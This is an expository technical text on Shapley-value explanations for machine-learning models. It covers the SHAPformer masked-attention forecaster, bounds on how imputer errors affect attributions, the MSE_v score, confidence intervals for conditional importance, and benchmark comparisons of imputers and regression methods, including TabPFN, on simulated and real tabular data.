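A model that accepts incomplete input needs no imputer. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) presents such a forecaster, SHAPformer. It uses a week of hourly electricity demand, along with calendar and weather data, to forecast demand for the following week.

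Replacing removed features with sampled values is awkward for this task. SHAP's Permutation Explainer draws every hourly value separately, so it can create a calendar in which Monday midnight precedes Friday noon. It also needs about 4.4 million model runs to explain one forecast. Hertel and colleagues wrote a sampler that moves whole days of demand together and shifts the calendar by a constant amount. Their sampler needs only 26,000 runs, but the sampled parts may still not fit together.

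SHAPformer instead blocks the model's access to the removed features. In an attention layer, each input $i$ has a score $a_i$, and the layer converts the scores to weights:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}.$$

Setting $a_i = -\infty$ gives input $i$ a weight of exactly zero, and the other weights still sum to 1. During training, SHAPformer hides each feature group with a probability of 50%, so it learns to forecast from the remaining groups. This follows the old idea of retraining the model on every subset, but random masks like VAEAC's make it possible with only one network.

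The seven past days of demand and six other series form 13 groups, and SHAPformer evaluates all 8,192 coalitions of them. On data from the German grid operator TransnetBW, an explanation took 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for the Permutation Explainer and 3.5 seconds for the careful sampler. Both samplers used only ten random orderings. On a synthetic dataset with one more group and a larger network, SHAPformer was slower than the careful sampler, taking 22 seconds compared with 8.

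The forecasts were about 1% less accurate than an ordinary transformer's, and training took roughly ten times as long. That tradeoff is reasonable for a grid operator who needs thousands of explanations, but less so for an analyst who wants only a few.

Hertel and colleagues also computed reference attributions for the synthetic data from the process that generated the series. SHAPformer's attributions were close to these, and it gave almost no importance to two irrelevant features. The Permutation Explainer, applied to an ordinary transformer, differed more from the reference on past demand, hour and weekday. SHAPformer's clear error was underestimating the importance of the month. The month's effect was small, about the size of the noise, and the network seems not to have learned it fully. The reference attributions took the dependence between features into account, which favours a conditional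 method, and Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that other attributions could be valid under other assumptions.

The SHAPformer paper describes the model's explanations as true to both the model and the data. This is reasonable in that the outputs for partial inputs come from the deployed model itself. But training does not force the output for a coalition to equal the average of the model's full forecasts over the missing values. The two are equal if the network has learned the expected demand for every coalition perfectly, and its error on the month shows that it had not.

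One limitation of SHAPformer's masking is that hiding a past day's demand also hides that day's weather and calendar features. Hertel and colleagues assume this has a negligible effect, because those features serve mainly as context for the hidden demand.

SHAPformer can't explain a forecaster already trained without masks. Neither can the related transformer in *Unifying Prediction and Explanation in Time-Series Transformers via Shapley-based Pretraining* (2025), which learns to output its prediction and Shapley-based attributions in a single pass. For other architectures, Hertel and colleagues suggest dropping random features during training. A GRU trained this way could also forecast from partial input, but an existing GRU would still need an imputer or a separate surrogate.

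## How an imputer's errors pass into the attributions

An explanation uses an imputer's fills only to estimate $v(S)$, and the Shapley formula then combines these estimates across many coalitions. A bad fill can therefore change the attributions a lot or not at all, depending on the model and on which coalitions it affects.

### From the value function to the attributions

Write $\hat v(S)$ for the estimate and $e(S) = \hat v(S) - v(S)$ for its error. The Shapley formula only subtracts values of $v$ and takes a weighted average, so the error in an attribution is the same formula applied to the errors:

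$$\hat\phi_j - \phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} w_S\,\bigl(e(S\cup\{j\}) - e(S)\bigr),$$

where $w_S$ is the fraction in the original formula. These weights add up to 1. If no error is larger than $\varepsilon$, each difference in the sum is at most $2\varepsilon$, and so is their weighted average. An attribution's error is therefore at most twice the largest error in $v(S)$.

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) proves a version of this for the whole list of attributions. With $M$ features, the Euclidean distance between the estimated and true lists is at most $2\sqrt{M}\,\varepsilon$. The same bound holds for methods that hide one feature at a time.

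The factor of 2 is slightly larger than necessary, because the full coalition needs no imputer and the empty one needs only the average prediction. If both values are correct, the limit falls to $2(1-1/M)\,\varepsilon$. In the hospital example with three features, an imputer that is wrong by up to 3 percentage points could change blood pressure's 9-point attribution by at most 4 points. It would change by the full 4 only in the unlucky case where every imputed estimate is 3 points too high when blood pressure is known and 3 points too low when it isn't.

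Other patterns of errors cancel out. If the values of all six partial coalitions are 3 points too high, blood pressure still gets exactly 9 points. More generally, an error that depends only on how many features are known does not change any attribution.

### From the imputed distribution to the value function

The total variation distance measures how far an imputer's distribution $q$ is from the true conditional distribution $p$:

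$$d_{TV}(p,q) = \frac12\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx.$$

For categorical variables, a sum replaces the integral. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to the same event.

Suppose a patient's age and heart rate are known, and the model's output depends only on which of three ranges their blood pressure falls in.

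| Blood pressure | Model's output | True probability | Imputer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | 28% | 30% | 15% |
| 100 to 140 | 18% | 50% | 60% |
| Above 140 | 13% | 20% | 25% |

The probabilities differ by 15, 10 and 5 points, and half their sum is 15, so the distance is 0.15. In other words, the imputer has put 15% of the probability in the wrong place. Moving that much probability can change the average output by at most 0.15 times the gap between the highest and lowest outputs. In general,

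$$|\hat v(S) - v(S)| \le (f_{\max}-f_{\min})\; d_{TV}(p,q).$$

Here the limit is 0.15 × 15, or 2.25 points. The actual error is 1.75 points, because the true value is 20% and the imputer gives 18.25%.

Lin and colleagues use the same step to compare the conditional distributions at two inputs. They write the output range as $2B$, where $B$ is the largest absolute output. For a model that outputs probabilities, the actual range is 1, so the limit is half of theirs.

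Together, the two steps limit an attribution's error to twice the model's output range times the largest total variation distance for any coalition. This limit shows which quantities affect the error, but it is rarely a practical guarantee. If the distance is 0.15 and the model can output anything from 0% to 100%, the limit is 30 points, more than the 20 points that the explanation divides among the features. A model such as $2x_1$ with Gaussian features has an unbounded output, so its error has no finite limit under this method. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are conservative because they rely on worst-case properties of the model.

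They also derive a limit for imputers that sometimes produce off-distribution inputs. Suppose two models differ by at most 1 percentage point on plausible inputs, but 5% of an imputer's draws are implausible. The models could disagree completely on those draws, so their values of $v(S)$ could differ by almost 6 percentage points. A conditional imputer with a few implausible draws therefore has a milder form of the problem with marginal imputation.

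### A wrong correlation with the right total

The earlier example with two features and the model $2x_1$ shows what a misfitted imputer does to the attributions. The true correlation is 0.8, but suppose that the imputer has learned 0.5. When only $x_2 = 1$ is known, it draws $x_1$ from a distribution with a mean of 0.5, so it estimates $v(\{2\})$ as 1.0 instead of 1.6. The attributions become

$$\hat\phi_1 = \tfrac12(2-0)+\tfrac12(2-1) = 1.5, \qquad \hat\phi_2 = \tfrac12(1-0)+\tfrac12(2-2) = 0.5.$$

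The correct attributions are 1.2 and 0.8. Other learned correlations would give other divisions of the same total.

| Learned correlation | Estimate of $v(\{2\})$ | Attributions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 1.6 | (1.2, 0.8) | 2 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | (1.05, 0.95) | 2 |

The total is always 2 because efficiency depends only on $v(\text{all})$ and $v(\text{none})$. The attributions would still add up correctly if every other entry in the value table were a random number. Checking the sum can catch a programming mistake in the Shapley formula, but not a bad imputer.

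The same misfit affects other models differently. For a model that outputs 1 when $x_1$ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, the correct $v(\{2\})$ at $x_2 = 1$ is 0.37, but the misfitted imputer gives 0.28. The total variation distance between the two conditional distributions is about 0.23, so the error at this input cannot exceed that for any model with outputs between 0 and 1.

For the model $x_1^2$, the misfit causes no error in the estimate at $x_2 = 1$. With a learned correlation of $r$, the imputed $x_1$ has mean $r$ and variance $1-r^2$, so its expected square is 1 whatever $r$ is. The imputer's mean is too low and its spread is too large, and the two errors cancel. At $x_2 = 2$ they don't cancel, and the estimate is 1.75 instead of 2.92. We therefore can't infer an explanation's accuracy from the imputer's accuracy without knowing the model and the input being explained.

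### Why one best guess is not enough

Even a perfect estimate of the conditional mean can give the wrong $v(S)$. For the model $x_1^2$ with $x_2 = 1$, the true distribution of $x_1$ has mean 0.8 and variance 0.36. Averaging the model's outputs over many draws gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1^2 \mid x_2=1] = 0.8^2 + 0.36 = 1.0,$$

whereas running the model once on the average fill gives $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The difference is exactly the variance that the single fill leaves out. For other smooth models, it is roughly half the model's curvature times the variance of the removed feature.

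At the input (1, 1), the prediction and the average prediction are both 1, so there is no difference to explain. With proper draws, both attributions are zero. With the average fill, $x_1$ gets 0.18 and $x_2$ gets −0.18, which suggests that the two features have opposite effects when neither has any. If the analyst also computes the baseline by filling both features with their means, the baseline is 0 and the attributions become 0.68 and 0.32.

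Linear models avoid this problem because their output at the average fill equals their average output over all possible fills. With nonlinear models, the problem affects imputers that fill in a single value, such as BRITS and SAITS, even when they rank first on an accuracy benchmark.

### Bias and sampling noise

An estimate from a finite number of draws also contains random noise. With $K$ independent draws, its expected squared error is

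$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat v_K(S)-v(S))^2\bigr] = \bigl(v_q(S)-v(S)\bigr)^2 + \frac{\operatorname{Var}_q(f)}{K}.$$

Here $v_q(S)$ is the average output the imputer would give with unlimited draws, and $\operatorname{Var}_q(f)$ is the variance of the model's output across the imputer's draws. The noise term shrinks as $1/K$, while the squared bias stays the same. Chen and colleagues make this distinction in their 2022 survey, where they trace the variance to sampling and the bias of conditional methods to how those methods model the conditional expectation.

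The next table gives the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) in $v(\{2\})$ for the model $2x_1$ at $x_2 = 1$.

| Draws | Imputer with the correct correlation, 0.8 | Imputer with correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.60 |

The correct imputer does better with 10 draws than the misfitted one does with any number. If repeating an explanation gives nearly the same attributions, there are enough draws, but the attributions may still be biased.

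Noise also partly averages out across coalitions. With eight features, separate draws for each coalition and equal noise in each, an attribution's standard error is about a fifth of that of a single $v(S)$. A wrong correlation between two features doesn't average out this way, because it pushes the estimate in the same direction whenever only one of them is known.

The bias from imputation can be large compared with the noise, as a related problem shows. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) estimates Shapley values from data collected at several sites, some of which lack whole groups of features. In one simulation, an estimate based on a single site had a variance of 0.088. Filling in the missing features reduced the variance to 0.008 but introduced a bias of 0.111. Replacing a mean fill with MICE, a standard method that predicts each incomplete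 column from the others, made almost no difference.

### Scoring an imputer without the true answer

With real data, nobody knows the true $v(S)$, so analysts can't measure these errors directly. They can still compare imputers with a score called MSE$_v$, which Olsen and colleagues credit to Frye and colleagues. It is the mean squared gap between the model's full prediction and the estimated $v(S)$, over $N$ test records and every coalition except the empty and full ones:

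$$\mathrm{MSE}_v = \frac{1}{2^M-2}\sum_S \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \Bigl(f(x^{(i)})-\hat v(S,x^{(i)})\Bigr)^2.$$

It may seem odd to compare $v(S)$ with the full prediction, since the two should differ whenever a removed feature matters. The justification is the same split of the squared error that lies behind regression estimates of $v(S)$. Averaged over records and coalitions, it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{MSE}_v] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-v(S))^2\bigr]}_{\text{the same for every imputer}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat v(S)-v(S))^2\bigr]}_{\text{error in the value function}}.$$

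The decomposition requires that $\hat v(S)$ use only the known features of each test record and that the imputer be fitted without the test records. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) derived it in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. They also proved a counterpart for classifiers, in which the KL divergence replaces the squared gap and the conditional expectation again comes closest to the full model.

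For the model $2x_1$, with unlimited draws, the terms are as follows.

| Imputer | Fixed term | Squared error in $v$ | Expected MSE$_v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct correlation, 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| Correlation 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| Marginal | 0.72 | 1.28 | 2.00 |

An analyst with real data sees only the last column. It ranks the three correctly as estimators of the conditional value function, but the analyst can't tell from it that 0.72 is the best possible score. As far as the analyst knows, an imputer that scores 0.90 might be nearly perfect or far from it. Olsen and colleagues point this out and add that the score measures errors in $v(S)$, and these errors can cancel in the Shapley formula. In their simulations, where they knew the true attributions, methods with a lower MSE$_v$ generally had more accurate attributions, though the two rankings didn't match exactly.

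One reason they can differ is that MSE$_v$ weights every coalition equally. With eight features, 70 of the 254 coalitions contain four features, but in the formula for one feature's attribution, the coalition containing only that feature has 35 times the weight of any of those 70. An imputer that handles medium-sized coalitions well could therefore score well while making its worst errors on the coalitions with the most weight in the attribution. Averaging over records can similarly hide poor estimates for unusual patients.

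The number of draws also affects the score. The noise term $\operatorname{Var}_q(f)/K$ is part of the error in $\hat v(S)$, so the same imputer scores worse on average with 10 draws than with 1,000. This penalty is fair if the analyst will use 10 draws, but it can mislead someone who wants to know which imputer has learned the better distribution.

MSE$_v$ also isn't a suitable measure of how well marginal imputation serves its own purpose. Jullum and colleagues treat marginal and conditional Shapley values as separate quantities, and MSE$_v$ measures closeness to only the conditional ones. In the table, marginal imputation has by far the worst score, yet it correctly shows that setting $x_2$ has no effect. A poor score for marginal imputation confirms that the features are dependent in a way that matters for the model's predictions, but it doesn't determine which of the two quantities the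 analyst should compute.

### Confidence intervals for conditional importance

MSE$_v$ compares imputers but doesn't tell an analyst how much an importance score might change with a different sample of records. Agostino Gnasso addresses this in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, published in September 2026. The paper gives confidence intervals for a feature's importance across a whole population, based on the same squared gap as MSE$_v$. Its value function is

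$$V(S) = -\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-v(S))^2\bigr],$$

and the importance $\Psi_j$ is feature $j$'s Shapley value for $V$. For the model $2x_1$, the expected squared gap is 4 with nothing known, 1.44 with $x_2$ known and 0 with $x_1$ known. This gives

$$\Psi_1 = \tfrac12(4-0)+\tfrac12(1.44-0)=2.72,\qquad \Psi_2=\tfrac12(4-1.44)+\tfrac12(0-0)=1.28.$$

The two importances add up to 4, the variance of the model's output. An importance is never negative, and it is zero only if learning the feature never changes $v$. The design follows SAGE, an importance measure that Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020. They defined SAGE with conditional expectations but used marginal draws in practice.

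Gnasso estimates the importances in three steps:

1. Divide the records into three groups. For each group, fit a Gaussian copula to the records in the other two.
2. Take 30 random orders of the features. For each record and order, use 20 draws per coalition to estimate how much the squared gap falls when feature $j$ becomes known.
3. Average the results over orders and records. Divide their standard deviation across records by $\sqrt n$ to get a standard error, and extend the 95% interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the average.

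The square of a noisy gap is too large on average, by the output variance divided by the number of draws. At the input (1, 1) with only $x_2$ known, the prediction is 2 and the correct $v$ is 1.6, so the squared gap should be 0.16. With 20 draws, the naive estimate averages 0.232. Gnasso avoids this by splitting the draws into two batches of ten, computing a gap from each and multiplying the two gaps. The batches' errors are independent, so the product of their errors averages to zero, and the estimate is correct on average if the copula is correct.

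The main theorems show that, with enough records, the estimates follow a normal distribution around the true importance and the 95% intervals contain it 95% of the time. These results depend on the assumption that the error in the estimated copula shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. This fairly slow rate can be enough because errors in $v$ enter the expected squared gap only as squares, as in the decomposition of MSE$_v$, and squaring $n^{-1/4}$ gives $n^{-1/2}$, the size of ordinary sampling error. A Gaussian copula meets this condition if the real dependence has that form. Vine copulas, which build up the dependence from pairs of features, are more flexible, but Gnasso assumes the required rate for them without proving it.

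Another theorem bounds the bias when the copula has the wrong form. Like the bounds above, it goes from a divergence between distributions to an error in $v$ and then to an error in importance. The bias is at most a constant times the square root of the KL divergence between the true copula and the closest one the method can fit. The constant is large: for a model with outputs between −1 and 1, no importance can exceed 1, but the bound drops below 1 only when the divergence is under about 0.002. The theorem therefore shows that a nearly correct copula gives a nearly correct importance, but it doesn't give a useful margin of error for most real data.

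In simulations with 500 records and five independent Gaussian features, the 95% intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.6, coverage was 93% for the first and 78% for the second. At a correlation of 0.9, it fell to 73% and 68%. In a separate set of runs at 0.9, more data lowered coverage for the first feature.

| Records | Actual standard deviation of the estimate | Average reported standard error | Coverage |
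|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 62% |
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 46% |

Gnasso attributes this to near-collinearity, which makes the conditional distributions hard to estimate. A simpler explanation is the random choice of orders. In this simulation, the first feature reduces the squared gap by 8.41 if it becomes known before the second feature, but by only 0.76 if after. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how many of the random orders put the first feature before the second. The paper's formula uses the same 30 orders for every record, so adding records doesn't reduce this noise, and the standard error doesn't include it.

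If each of the three groups has its own 30 orders, this noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.40. Combining it with the reported standard errors gives 0.50, 0.45 and 0.43, close to the actual values in the table. This noise would also explain why the intervals work for independent features, since in a linear model their contributions don't depend on the order. The remedy would then be more orders, or all 32 coalitions, rather than a better imputer. Gnasso mentions that the number of orders should be at least comparable to the number of records for this error to be negligible.

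Gnasso also tested a wrong copula by generating two features with a Clayton copula, which ties low values together more tightly than high ones, and fitting a Gaussian copula to them. The first feature's importance came out 0.109 too low and the second's 0.094 too high, so the misfit mainly moved importance from the first to the second, as in the two-feature example. Coverage was 80% and 88%, higher than with the correct copula at a correlation of 0.9, so the low coverage may come partly from the random orders.

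The intervals apply to a feature's average importance, not to one patient's attributions. Gnasso explains that intervals for a single case would have to rely on records close to that case, which makes them much harder to get right with a limited sample.

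## Experiments on tabular data

The bounds on an imputer's error are too loose to predict how accurate a real explanation will be, so researchers measure the error directly. Most start with simulated data, for which they can compute the true attributions.

### Simulating data with a known answer

The usual experiment has four steps.

1. Choose a joint distribution whose conditional distributions have known formulas, such as a Gaussian, and draw training and test records from it.
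2. Generate an outcome for each record from a chosen formula plus noise, and fit a predictive model to the training records.
3. For each test record and coalition, draw thousands of fills from the true conditional distribution and average the model's outputs. This gives the true $v(S)$, and the Shapley formula turns these values into true attributions.
4. Give each method only the training records and the model, and compare its attributions with the true ones.

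The standard score is the mean absolute error (MAE) over $N$ test records and $M$ features:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl|\hat\phi_j(x^{(i)})-\phi_j(x^{(i)})\bigr|.$$

In the two-feature example with the model $2x_1$, the true conditional attributions are 1.2 and 0.8. An imputer that has learned a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.5 and 0.5, so its error at that input is 0.3. Marginal imputation gives 2 and 0, an error of 0.8.

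The true attributions describe the fitted model, even if that model predicts badly. They are also defined as conditional attributions, so a large error for marginal imputation only shows how much marginal attributions differ from conditional ones.

### Early results

Aas and colleagues simulated three or ten features with Gaussian, skewed or two-peaked distributions. With three Gaussian features and a linear model, marginal imputation did well when the features were independent, but every conditional method beat it once the correlation passed 0.05. The Gaussian imputer was best on Gaussian data, and copying from similar records was best on two-peaked data.

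Their simulation with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features gave the clearest differences. The MAE was 1.182 for marginal imputation, 0.377 for the Gaussian imputer and 0.307 for copying from similar records. Combining the last two by coalition size, as they recommend, reduced it to 0.199. TreeSHAP, which was supposed to handle dependence, scored 1.181, almost the same as marginal imputation.

They also explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. For one customer, the combined method found that one group of related features raised the predicted risk more than any other group, while marginal imputation found that the same group lowered it the most. The true attributions are unknown, but the example shows that the choice of method can reverse an explanation.

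Frye and colleagues found a real dataset where the best possible score is known. Their drug-use data have only ten yes-or-no features, so exact matches are common enough to estimate $v(S)$ directly. They scored each method with a version of MSE$_v$ that weights coalitions as the Shapley formula does. Subtracting the best achievable score, 0.0436, from each method's score leaves the squared error in $v(S)$.

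| Method | Score | Squared error in $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal imputation | 0.0634 | 0.0198 |
| Generator | 0.0536 | 0.0100 |
| Surrogate regression | 0.0441 | 0.0005 |

The generator had half the error of marginal imputation, and surrogate regression had almost none. Surrogate regression also varied less between training runs and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations.

Olsen and colleagues introduced VAEAC for Shapley values and tested it by explaining a random forest on skewed, strictly positive features from a Burr distribution. In larger problems, where they could evaluate only a sample of the coalitions, training VAEAC on the masks in that sample made it significantly more accurate. VAEAC also did very well on Burr data in the group's later comparison.

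### The comparative study

These early papers each tested a few methods, mostly to support a new one. In their 2023 comparative study, Olsen and colleagues ran methods of every main type on the same problems, covering 884 simulation settings. The main simulations have eight Gaussian features, 1,000 training records and 250 predictions to explain. The correlation between neighbouring features is 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and it falls as features get further apart. At the highest setting, the correlation between the first and last features is still 0.48.

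The outcome formulas range from a plain sum to cosines of all eight features with products of some pairs. For most of these formulas, the fitted model had the same form as the formula. Two other models, a projection pursuit regression and a random forest, had to learn the form from the data.

The Gaussian and copula imputers were the most accurate in most settings with dependent features, partly because the study used Gaussian data. On Burr data, the Gaussian imputer dropped in the ranking. An imputer that assumed a Burr distribution was the most accurate, and VAEAC was generally second.

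The other methods matter more to an analyst who doesn't know the distribution. At correlations of 0.3 and 0.5, the generators (VAEAC and conditional inference trees) usually came next. At 0.9, separate regression overtook them, especially with projection pursuit. This is probably because the regression learns from full predictions, which scatter around $v(S)$, and they scatter less when the known features nearly determine the removed ones. For the model $2x_1$ with only $x_2$ known, the variance of this scatter is $4(1-\rho^2)$, which falls from 4 with independent features to 0.76 at a correlation of 0.9.

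The regression also has to be flexible enough. Separate linear regression was the best method for a linear model with dependent features, because $v(S)$ is then linear too, but it did poorly when the model contained products of features. Generalized additive models handled cosine terms but did worse than projection pursuit when the formula included products of two features.

Marginal imputation was among the best methods for independent features and often the worst for highly dependent ones. It ranked higher with only 100 training records, when the other methods had little data to learn from, and lower with 5,000 or more.

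The imputers' rankings changed little when the predictive model was poor, as expected if the true attributions describe the fitted model. In one experiment, the order was much the same for the random forest, whose squared prediction error was 7.36, as for the additive model, whose error was 1.32. The theoretical minimum was 1.

Olsen and colleagues tuned the settings of most regression methods by cross-validation but used default settings for the imputers. This favoured regression, and they acknowledge that it was unfair.

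Their practical advice follows from these results:

- Use marginal draws if the features have almost no dependence.
- Use a parametric imputer, such as the Gaussian or the copula, if its assumptions nearly fit the data. The copula is the safer of the two.
- Otherwise, use a generator or a separate regression that resembles the model being explained. Projection pursuit is often a good compromise between speed and accuracy.
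- Choose regression if users need explanations immediately. Choose an imputer to explain several models trained on the same data, since the same draws serve all of them.
- With many features, fitting a regression for every coalition becomes impossible. VAEAC or surrogate regression may still work, probably with lower accuracy, and grouping the features also helps.

### TabPFN on simulated data

Olsen and Christensen added TabPFN to this comparison in February 2026. They reused one of the hardest simulations, with cosines and nonlinear products of two pairs of features. The model being explained was additive, with extra terms for those pairs.

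The parametric imputers were again the most accurate, and the data again matched their assumptions. TabPFN was the most accurate regression method, both with a separate regression for each coalition and as a surrogate. It was less accurate than the generators when features were independent, close to them at a correlation of 0.3, and more accurate at 0.5 and 0.9. The older finding that regression benefits from dependence between features therefore also holds for TabPFN.

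A single pass through the network was faster than the default eight and about as accurate. The three versions of TabPFN also performed alike, including one trained on real tables as well as synthetic ones. The parametric imputers became notably less accurate when Olsen and Christensen replaced the Gaussian data with Burr data, and TabPFN did worse when they replaced the additive model with a random forest.

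### Five tests on real data

For real data, Olsen and Christensen used the same datasets and predictive models as the comparative study, so the results of both papers can be compared in one table. The Abalone models predict the age of a shellfish from its size and weight, with or without its sex. The others predict the progression of diabetes, the quality of red wine, and whether an adult earns more than 50,000 dollars. The scores are MSE$_v$, for which lower is better, and they are comparable only within a column because each dataset has its own unknown minimum.

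| Method | Abalone, 7 features | Abalone with sex, 8 | Diabetes, 10 | Wine, 11 | Adult, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal imputation | 8.679 | 9.144 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Gaussian imputer | 1.349 | – | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Copula imputer | 1.223 | – | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| VAEAC | 1.182 | 1.180 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate linear regression | 1.684 | 1.581 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
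| Separate projection pursuit | 1.169 | 1.185 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 1.259 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate boosted trees | 1.190 | 1.213 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Separate TabPFN | 1.135 | 1.145 | 0.125 | 0.144 | 0.029 |
| Surrogate TabPFN, direct | 6.501 | 7.277 | 0.449 | 0.245 | 0.088 |

The separate TabPFN row is for version 2 with eight passes, and the direct row is for the default version 2.5. On Wine, the best version of separate TabPFN scored 0.129.

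TabPFN has the best score on both Abalone datasets and on Diabetes. Its 4% lead over VAEAC on the first Abalone dataset understates the improvement, because each score includes a fixed term that no method can remove. If that term were 1.10, for example, TabPFN's squared error in $v(S)$ would be 0.035, less than half of VAEAC's 0.082.

The lead on Diabetes is too small to matter. The model there is linear, so plain linear regression estimates $v(S)$ almost as well, with a score of 0.126.

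The surrogate network of Frye and colleagues did much worse in these tests than in their own paper. The comparative study's version scored 0.085 on Adult, twice as high as marginal imputation. On a version of the same census data, Frye and colleagues found the opposite order, with 0.0250 for their surrogate and 0.0344 for marginal draws. Their score weights coalitions differently, but they also tuned the network's settings on held-out data, whereas the comparative study skipped tuning on real data to save time. The accuracy of a surrogate network seems to depend on how carefully it is trained.

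### Matching the regression to the model

TabPFN's weak result on Wine fits a pattern in the table, where methods score better when they resemble the model being explained. The Wine model is a random forest, whose output jumps when a feature crosses a threshold. Separate random forests score best, followed by boosted trees, which also produce jumps. Smooth methods such as projection pursuit do much worse. The order reverses on Abalone, where the model is a smooth projection pursuit regression.

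Suppose a model outputs 1 when $x_1$ exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise. If $x_1$ is known, $v(S)$ is the same step function, which a smooth regression would approximate with a slope. If only a correlated feature $x_2$ is known, $v(S)$ is the probability that $x_1$ exceeds 1, which rises smoothly with $x_2$. A random forest would then approximate a smooth curve with small steps. The shape of $v(S)$ therefore depends on both the model and which features are known, but $v(S)$ keeps the model's jumps whenever the coalition includes the feature that causes them.

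Imputers avoid this difficulty because they run the model itself on each completed record, and so reproduce the jumps in its output. This may be why VAEAC and even the Gaussian imputer beat TabPFN on Wine, although the wine data are far from Gaussian.

Olsen and Christensen say that where TabPFN isn't the best method, it is only marginally worse. That is fair for Adult, where it scored 0.029 and boosted trees scored 0.026, but on Wine it scored 0.129 to 0.145, about twice the random forests' 0.071. The fixed term should be no higher than about 0.071, so most versions of TabPFN have nearly the same squared error in $v(S)$ as marginal imputation, which ignores the dependence between features. An analyst with a tree-based model has good reason to try a tree-based regression first.

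### Why TabPFN needs examples of missing columns

The direct approach, whose context contains no examples of missing columns, scored worse than marginal imputation on Diabetes, Wine and Adult. This fits Olsen and Christensen's suspicion that TabPFN's synthetic training tables also included few such examples.

Putting such examples in the context recovered most of the lost performance. On the first Abalone dataset, the default version's score fell from 6.501 to 1.191, and to 1.163 with a separate context for each coalition size. Separate TabPFN was still better, at 1.137 for this version.

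The remaining gap probably comes from the 50,000-row limit. With seven features, the single context holds about 397 records per coalition. With the ten features of Diabetes, it holds only 49, and there the surrogate scored 0.156, compared with 0.125 for separate TabPFN. Olsen and Christensen suggest training TabPFN further on tables with entire columns missing. This training would be needed only once, because the surrogate uses the same network for every coalition.

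### What a poor score for marginal imputation means

Marginal imputation scored 8.679 on Abalone, more than seven times the score of any of the better methods. The features are three lengths and four weights with an average correlation of 0.89, so independent draws can easily produce an animal whose meat weighs more than the whole animal.

The score shows that marginal draws estimate the conditional $v(S)$ very badly. The fixed term should be no higher than about TabPFN's 1.135, so the squared error of marginal imputation is at least about 7.5, which corresponds to a typical error of 2.7 years in the expected age.

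It doesn't show that marginal attributions misdescribe the model. Take the earlier models $2x_1$ and $5x_1 - 3x_2$, which make identical predictions when the two features are always equal. If the features follow a standard normal distribution, marginal imputation gives the first model an MSE$_v$ of 2:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(2t-2t)^2\bigr] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(2t-0)^2\bigr] = 2,$$

where $t$ is the common value of the two features. The second has an MSE$_v$ of 17:

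$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(2t-5t)^2\bigr] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(2t+3t)^2\bigr] = 17.$$

Always guessing the average prediction, 0, would score 4. Yet the marginal attributions describe each formula correctly. The second model scores badly because its large opposing terms cancel on real records but not when the imputer separates the features. A model with seven highly correlated measurements could easily have such terms. They may explain part of the Abalone score, though neither paper reports testing this.

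Low correlations can also be misleading. The continuous features in Adult have an average correlation of only 0.06, but marginal imputation still scored 0.041, compared with 0.026 for the best method. The average leaves out the categorical features, some of which overlap heavily with other features. Education, for example, appears both as a category and as a number. An analyst should check the categorical features too before assuming that dependence is negligible and using marginal draws.

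Even among marginal methods, the choice of data to draw from affects which features look important. In their house-price data, Xu and colleagues found that marginal draws from all the training records gave great weight to a home's quality grade. Drawing instead from a small set of cluster averages, as is common to save time, shifted the emphasis to floor area. Conditional draws also emphasised floor area.

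### Run times

The methods' relative speed depends on how many predictions need explaining. In one simulation in the comparative study, the Gaussian imputer took 37 minutes of processor time to explain 250 predictions, or about nine seconds each. Running the additive model nearly 16 million times took up almost all of this. A linear model could do the same number of runs in three seconds. Separate projection pursuit took 100 seconds to train and then explained all 250 predictions in half a second. The surrogate neural networks took between seven and fourteen hours, mainly because of tuning.

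These are the times for three of the real datasets, including training.

| Method | Abalone with sex | Wine | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAEAC | 11.8 hours | 6.2 hours | 5.5 days |
| Separate projection pursuit | 3.6 minutes | 25 minutes | 14.5 days |
| Separate boosted trees | 18 minutes | 1.7 hours | 35 days |
| Separate random forests | 2.5 hours | 9.4 hours | 99 days |
| Separate TabPFN, eight passes | 4.4 minutes | 28 minutes | 3 days |
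| Separate TabPFN, one pass | 1.2 minutes | 9 minutes | 11 hours |

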